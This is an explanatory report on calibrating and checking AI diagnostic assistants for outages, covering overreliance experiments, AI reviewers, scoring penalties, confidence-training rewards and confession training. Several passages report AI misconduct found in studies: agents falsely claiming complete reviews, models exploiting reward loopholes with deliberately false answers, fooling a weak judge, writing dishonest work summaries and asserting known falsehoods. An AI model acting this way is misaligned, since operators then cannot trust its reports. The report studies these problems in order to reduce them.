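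People respond to an AI's stated confidence even when it doesn't indicate whether the AI is right. In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues chose the claims so that the AI's certainty was high for half of its correct verdicts and half of its wrong ones. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. Some participants also saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which pointed out where the evidence agreed or conflicted. The explanation had no significant effect on how often they used the verdicts, and some found it confusing.

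An uncalibrated confidence score on a diagnosis could misdirect operators in the same way. They would check some diagnoses and skip others for no good reason, like the operator in the calculation who checks 30% at random.

### Asking for the operator's view first

An interface can withhold the AI's diagnosis until the operator has recorded their own view. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, meaning anything that interrupts a quick judgement to make a person think. Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for the same purpose.

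Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions for AI advice in 2021. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that these designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. This matters at work because engineers can stop using a tool that annoys them.

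Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The designs were especially ineffective for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. In another test it cites, showing people only part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but showing the whole solution worked better.

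Writing down a guess before reading the diagnosis can help operators catch an error only if they have some idea of the cause. An engineer who built the shop might write "database connections?" and then be surprised by a report that blames the release. Someone on call for forty unfamiliar services might write down a guess and then defend it against a correct diagnosis. The interface should also hide the operator's guess from the assistant until the assistant has finished investigating, so that it does not simply adopt the guess.

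Having operators look at the main graphs and note a suspect may add less time than it seems. JustDiag took 7.6 minutes for an average case, and an operator could do this during the wait. With an assistant that answers in 40 seconds, as one did at Westermo, the same step would delay the repair. A company could then require it only for diagnoses marked as doubtful, or instead ask the operator for one reason why the diagnosis might be wrong. Nobody seems to have tried either option during an outage.

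### A second AI as checker

A second AI can review a diagnosis without taking up the operator's time, but it can also accept false information too readily. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied language models that look for security flaws in code using notes from an analysis tool. They used 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one, and replaced some of the tool's notes with false ones. These were either false assurances that the code contained a safety check or false alarms that a check was missing. The models could have refuted both by reading the code.

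False assurances did far more harm than false alarms. One DeepSeek model caught 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true, but only 64% when they contained false assurances. For two of the other models, the drop was 19 points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it, because the models searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. The DeepSeek model disputed the notes in 80% of its answers to false alarms, but only 28% of its answers to false assurances.

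The model missed these errors mostly because it did not check the claims. When prompted to check them one by one, the same model refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

Diagnostic reports contain many assurances, such as "the database is healthy" or "nothing else changed that night." The Westermo staff worried that such an assurance would keep them from looking at part of a log. An AI reviewer that reads the same report might also skip that part.

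Liu and Gao tried several remedies. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but by only 7 points on new functions, which could have been chance. Printing the cited line of code beside each note did not help, even when the line contradicted the note. A separate checking step worked better. The model first compared every claim with the code, then did the audit with a list of the claims the code contradicted. This raised detection from 54% to 66% on new functions with false assurances. A second model improved by 6 points, which was not statistically significant.

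In the claim-by-claim test, the DeepSeek model also rejected 45% of the tool's genuine concerns, so a similar checker for diagnoses might dispute many correct ones. The checker would also need to query the telemetry itself, because a report alone gives it nothing independent to compare the claims with.

Vyas and Mercangöz compared an AI reviewer with other ways of checking proposed repairs, rather than diagnoses. When no AI intervened in their simulated plant, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a shutdown. When an AI chose the repairs, the number of shutdowns depended on the model and the check.

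| Check on the proposed repair | Shutdowns, GPT-5 nano (repeated decisions) | Shutdowns, GPT-5 nano (decisions on new alarms) | Shutdowns, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by the same model | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Simulation of the repair | 5 | 7 | 12 |

The AI reviewer made things worse in two of these three comparisons, and it made no difference for two other models. The fixed rules required the AI to support each repair with measurements from a trusted record, and its own diagnosis did not count as evidence. Simulation could catch repairs that seemed plausible but were harmful. In one scenario, an AI with no reviewer lowered a leaking drum's target level, which drained the drum faster and moved the shutdown up from about minute 46 to minute 23. The version with simulation cut production instead and kept the plant running.

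Each scenario was run only once, so differences of one or two shutdowns mean little. The simulation was also an exact copy of the plant, which no real company has. The rules did not help every model, and part of their benefit may have come from the structured form they made the AI fill in. The results still suggest that an independent record of the system is a better safeguard than another opinion from the same model.

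### Too many warnings

A design that makes people more sceptical can also make them reject correct diagnoses. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers. Even the participants who had the source documents on screen declined to use 27% of the AI's correct verdicts. Constant warnings can also put people off using a tool. Liu and Gao note that software developers give false alarms as a main reason for not using code analysers.

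In the calculation, an assistant that marks every diagnosis as doubtful gives operators no useful information. They lose 6.8 minutes per diagnosis if they obey the warnings and 9 if they learn to ignore them. Even accurate warnings lose most of their value if operators stop heeding them. If operators check only half of the 30% of diagnoses that the assistant marks, the average time lost rises from 4.3 minutes to 6.7, about the same as if they checked everything.

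How quickly operators would stop heeding warnings is unknown. The experiments on stated confidence took participants between 6 and 30 minutes on average, but an engineer may see the same label for years.

With the figures above, warning operators to check a diagnosis saves time on average only if the diagnosis has more than about a 10% chance of being wrong. A specific warning is also more useful than one like "This diagnosis may be wrong," which applies to every report. If the diagnosis had included the line "I could not see which jobs were running on the database," the shop's operator would have known where to look.

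A company can test its warnings on past incidents by comparing the error rates of diagnoses with and without a warning. If the two rates are about the same, operators are right to ignore the warnings.

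## Can an AI be trained to report honestly how sure it is?

An AI can be trained to report honestly how sure it is, at least for the kinds of question it trains on. With the right reward, small models have learned to state confidence within a few percentage points of their accuracy on such questions. On unfamiliar questions the gap is usually much larger. The experiments used trivia, maths and simulated household tasks, so they are indirect evidence of how well the method would work for diagnosing system failures.

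### Why guessing pays

Test scores, like raters who approve convincing answers, are a source of false certainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

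Developers compare models by such scores, which can favour the less reliable model. On a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Diagnostic benchmarks have the same problem. On ITBench-AA, an attempt that misses a true cause scores zero, so an assistant that reports it cannot find the cause scores no higher than one that identifies a healthy database as the cause.

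The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, and let a wrong answer cost L points. On average, answering earns:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

"I don't know" still earns 0, so answering pays only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make a model answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold t, set L / (1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t / (1 − t)

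The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for the 75% threshold. With a penalty of 3, a diagnosis that has a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the assistant should withhold it. A diagnosis with an 80% chance earns 0.2 on average.

An operator could set the threshold by comparing the time a wrong diagnosis wastes with the time a right one saves. If a right diagnosis saves 20 minutes and a wrong one wastes 60, the threshold is 75%, because the expected saving and the expected loss are equal at that confidence.

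In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of stating in the question how errors are scored. Four models answered 4,326 factual questions with and without a safeguard, in which the model answers twice and says "I don't know" if the two answers disagree. Each cell in the table gives the score without the safeguard, then with it.

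| | Accuracy, with no scoring rule in the question | Score with a stated rule equivalent to losing 1 point per error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop it. When the question included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score. Including the rule helped even without the safeguard. With a one-point penalty for errors, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the penalty was left out of the question and 0.18 when it was included.

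The models still guessed far too often when the penalty for errors was high. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. Newer models have replaced all four, but the result suggests that telling an assistant the penalty for a mistake is not enough by itself to prevent excessive guessing.

Developers can also build the penalty into training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty gives the model only one threshold. Operators need a different threshold for restarting a service than for deleting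 data. The paper's method trains a single model to follow whatever threshold the request specifies.

### A reward for stated confidence

An operator may want to see the 60% diagnosis anyway, provided that the report gives its confidence as 60%. Training can reward this too. Let y be 1 if the diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the confidence that the assistant states. The reward is:

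reward = y − (q − y)²

The y term adds to the assistant's reward when its answer is right. The squared term, called the Brier score, subtracts more from the reward the further the assistant's stated confidence was from the actual outcome.

If the diagnosis has a chance p of being right, the assistant earns 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² otherwise. The average is:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

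The assistant controls q, and the average is highest when q equals p. For a diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right, the figures are:

| Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

An assistant that states its confidence honestly receives an average reward of p², where p is the probability that its diagnosis is right. This grows with p, so the assistant also does best by giving the diagnosis most likely to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposed this reward for training reasoning models and proved that the average reward is highest when a model does both.

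Rewarding calibration alone would be a mistake, because the assistant could get the highest possible reward by giving a diagnosis it knows to be false and stating zero confidence. Without the y term, that report earns 0, while an honest 60% diagnosis earns −0.24 on average.

Even with y in the reward, some penalties let a model score higher by giving a deliberately false answer with zero confidence. The logarithmic score is log(q) for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence, so the penalty for a confident error has no limit. When this score is added to y, an honest diagnosis with 60% confidence averages −0.07 (using natural logarithms), while a deliberately false one with zero confidence gets 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that accuracy fell under two rewards with this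 loophole, except for one model under one of the rewards. The models mostly exploited the loophole by declining to answer, which the tests counted as wrong.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, avoided the problem while using only the logarithmic score. Their model answers first, and training rewards only its stated confidence, so it cannot gain by giving a worse answer. Its accuracy was 63.1% before and after training.

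### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that require facts from two different paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed. This resembles diagnosis with missing telemetry, because the model has to detect that evidence is missing. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on trivia questions with no accompanying text.

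Both teams measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. They also measured separation, the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Each cell below lists the comparison model's figure first and the confidence-trained model's second. Damani and colleagues' comparison model was trained on correctness alone, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues' had no extra training.

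| Test questions | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, same kind as in training | 0.37 → 0.03 | 50% → 69% |
| Damani and colleagues, six unfamiliar sets | 0.46 → 0.21 | 50% → 68% |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, same kind as in training | 0.35 → 0.02 | 59% → 86% |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, medical exam questions | 0.45 → 0.11 | 51% → 66% |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, common-sense questions | 0.28 → 0.29 | 54% → 64% |

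On familiar questions, the calibration error of Damani and colleagues' model almost disappeared, and this lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. On unfamiliar questions, the results ranged from a large improvement to none.

Prompting improved calibration much less than training did. When Damani and colleagues told the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on familiar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The confidence-trained model's error was 0.09 even without such an analysis.

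A company that cannot retrain its assistant could train a separate model to predict when the assistant is right. On maths problems, this matched confidence training on calibration and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (78% against 67%). But such predictors can fail badly on new material. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained one on their model's internal numbers, and its calibration error was 0.02 on trivia and 0.48 on common-sense questions.

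None of the models in these two experiments had more than 9 billion parameters. The math behind the reward is the same for a large model, but these results don't show how much a large model would improve.

### Confidence in a whole investigation

An AI can be well calibrated about each step of an investigation and still be poorly calibrated about the final diagnosis. If ten independent steps must all succeed and each has a 95% chance, the investigation has about a 60% chance of succeeding. That calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that can recover from mistakes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that when an agent retries a failed query or changes its plan, one failed step does not necessarily make the investigation fail.

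*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares three simple ways to get one confidence score for a whole run. For a common agent design that alternates reasoning and actions, using the last step's confidence gave a calibration error of 0.31, using the average gave 0.29, and using the least confident step gave 0.26. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes an estimate based on the word probabilities from the entire run.

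Combining the confidence of individual steps would not have exposed the checkout error, because the assistant's mistake was failing to make a query. Training on final outcomes has a better chance of catching this kind of error. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent to state its confidence at every step and scored each statement by whether the whole task succeeded. The agent ran on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and worked in simulated households, text adventures and an online shop.

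With training on recorded runs, separation rose from near chance to between 68% and 85%. The 10% of steps with the highest confidence led to success about 4.3 times as often as the average step. In live training on the household tasks, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. *RL-ARC* (2026) also extends Damani and colleagues' approach, applying it to the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning.

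A diagnostic assistant might learn in this way that it is wrong four times in ten when it attributes a failure to a release without checking neighbouring services. It could then lower its confidence in such a diagnosis, even when everything it has retrieved supports it. It could do this without identifying what it had missed, but only if its training included enough cases of this kind.

### Admissions in a separate report

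An operator cannot tell from a confidence figure what the assistant left out. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that overclaimed were also more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted. Similarly, a diagnostic assistant could report that it had ruled out every other service without having checked them all.

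OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to disclose uncertainty and failures to follow instructions. After the model answers, a further message asks it for a "confession", which lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps the reward it gained by cheating and gets more for admitting it. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's researchers comparing this to an "anonymous tip line".

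In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of responses. That is a percentage of all responses, including those with nothing to confess, so the percentage of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. If half of the responses had broken an instruction, the model would have failed to confess about 9% of those violations.

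The most encouraging result came from training with a weak judge. As the model learned to fool the judge, its main answers became less accurate, but its confessions became more accurate. This matters for diagnosis because engineers who rate an assistant after reading only its summary are also weak judges.

However, OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as when the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Most wrong diagnoses probably come from similar confusion. An assistant that honestly blames the checkout release has no wrongdoing to confess, but it could still report that it never examined the account service. Ordinary software could also list unexamined services by comparing the query log with a dependency map, so the operator would not have to rely on the assistant's honesty.

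Models can also report faults they may not have. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked models about traits that nobody had trained them to show, such as inventing citations. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reported having four such traits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on no more than 2.5%. Some of Llama's reports may have been true, since ordinary models sometimes invent citations. But an operator who received many false reports would waste time checking sound evidence.

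Adding a "problems encountered" field to a report template is unlikely to achieve as much as training. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a self-report that the prompt asks a model to write alongside its main answer. The self-report repeated the account in the main answer. A more specific request may do better. The same paper cites a finding by Guo and colleagues that an instruction to report problems reduced deceptive reporting when tools failed.

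*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates honest reporting from the main task more completely than confessions do. It trains the honest reporter as an add-on that is switched off while the model does its main work. Training the reporter therefore cannot make the main answers worse, which is a possible side effect of training a model to confess.

### What system cards report

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran and the problems it found. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), which cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those two models, Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work at a rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

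If the two rates come from comparable tests, developers can greatly reduce false reports of completed work. But an honest summary can still be wrong, as when an assistant traces a crash to the wrong line of code and honestly reports that conclusion. An operator also needs to know how often the model's confident answers are right. Kaddour and colleagues measured something closer to this on programming tasks.

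*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as one of the parts of honesty that Anthropic assesses, and reports that the model beat earlier Claude models on nearly every honesty measure. In a September 2026 card, Anthropic describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". It more often asserted claims it knew to be false when told to in a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model.

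Companies that deploy diagnostic assistants also write system prompts for them. A rule such as "always state a single root cause" could lead a model to express more certainty than the evidence supports, even though the rule doesn't require lying.

### Where the right answers come from

All the rewards for confidence depend on knowing whether the answer was right. Researchers can look up the answer to a trivia question, but someone has to establish the cause of an outage.

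Engineers can deliberately introduce thousands of faults into a test system and know the cause of each. But these faults may not occur in the same proportions as real ones, and the right level of confidence depends on how common each real fault is. Suppose a bad release and an exhausted database produce the same evidence. If the training set has equal numbers of each, an assistant should learn to give each diagnosis 50% confidence. At a company where bad releases are nine times as common, the assistant should be 90% sure that the release is the cause.

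A company's past incidents have more realistic proportions, but there are few of them. Damani and colleagues used 20,000 training questions, whereas the test of JustDiag used 66 incidents. Even checking calibration takes many cases. If a perfectly calibrated assistant gives 100 diagnoses at 80% confidence, the number it gets right could easily fall anywhere from 72 to 88 by chance.

The recorded causes can also be wrong. If the checkout rollback had seemed to work by coincidence, training on the shop's records would reward the assistant for being confident that the release caused the failure. Engineers can disagree about which diagnoses are right, as the two at Volvo did. And if the assistant writes the final account of each incident, its diagnoses would be graded partly against its own account.

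It may be best to combine the two sources by training an assistant on introduced faults, then adjusting its confidence using past incidents in which engineers confirmed the cause with a separate test. Training a model to confess requires less verified information. OpenAI reports that its confession training worked without labels showing whether the model had really complied, because the judge assessed how well the evidence supported the confession. Such a judge could help check an assistant's claims about what it did, but would be much less useful for checking the diagnosis without knowing the true cause.

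### Several true causes

The reward treats each diagnosis as right or wrong, but a failure can have several causes at once. Suppose the shop's reporting job leaked connections, the database had a low connection limit, and no rule closed idle connections. If fixing any one of these would have prevented the outage, an assistant could reasonably be 90% sure that each was a cause.

Those confidences add up to 270%. Damani and colleagues treat a total above 100% as a sign of overconfidence, and found such totals on unfamiliar questions even after training. The test is sound for questions with one right answer, but not for causes that act together. A training label that named only the reporting job would also be harmful, because it would teach the assistant to doubt the other two causes.

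Bani-Harouni and colleagues ran the nearest equivalent, using questions with several right answers and asking for a separate confidence in each answer. Training reduced calibration error from 0.53 to 0.08 and raised separation from 60% to 69%. However, those questions ask for lists of facts that are true independently of one another, while the causes of a failure often matter only in combination.

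An AI's stated confidence would be clearer if it applied to a claim the operator could test, such as "stopping the reporting job will let checkout requests succeed". That claim is true or false even if the failure has other causes, and it answers the operator's immediate question. Engineers could label such claims as true or false by replaying the failure in a test system and trying each repair separately.

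### New kinds of failure

An assistant that learns from past failures how confident to be may badly misjudge its confidence on a new kind of failure. Even after training, Damani and colleagues' model had an average calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions. With that error, an assistant that states 90% confidence might be right only about 70% of the time. Engineers also keep changing the systems they run, so a well-calibrated assistant could become overconfident after a move to a different database.

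An AI assistant can be well calibrated overall but overconfident about some kinds of failure. Suppose it gives every diagnosis at 70% confidence, and is right about 90% of failures caused by releases and 50% of those caused by databases. If the two kinds are equally common, its overall calibration is perfect, but its diagnoses of database failures are right only half the time. A company can look for this by checking calibration separately for each kind of failure, although some kinds will have very few cases.

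Developers could prepare an assistant for the common problem of missing telemetry by adapting Damani and colleagues' technique of removing paragraphs. They would introduce faults into a test system, hide some of the telemetry at random and reward the assistant's confidence as before. The assistant might learn to be less sure when it cannot see the database, but it would be less likely to learn anything about a type of fault absent from its training.

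### Calibrated confidence that does not help

An AI's confidence can be perfectly calibrated without helping an operator decide which diagnoses to check. For example, an assistant that diagnoses 100 failures and gets 80 right is calibrated if it reports 80% confidence in every diagnosis, but the operator can't use those identical scores to find the 20 that are wrong.

| | Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Wrong |
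|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Assistant B | 95% | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Assistant B | 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 |

Both assistants have a calibration error of zero. Assistant A gives the operator no reason to check one diagnosis before another, so finding all 20 errors means checking all 100 diagnoses. With Assistant B, the operator can find 16 of the errors by checking only the 20 low-confidence diagnoses. On the separation measure used above, A scores 50% and B scores 87.5%.

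Damani and colleagues' reward favours Assistant B. A diagnosis reported with an honest confidence of p earns p² on average, so A earns 0.64 per diagnosis, while B earns 0.8 × 0.95² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.73. Training should therefore push a model to behave like B if it has any information that helps tell its right diagnoses from its wrong ones.

If the system never recorded that information, reporting 80% confidence in every diagnosis may be the most honest answer, and better telemetry would help more than further training. A company choosing an assistant should ask for counts like those in the table, because calibration error alone would not distinguish A from B.
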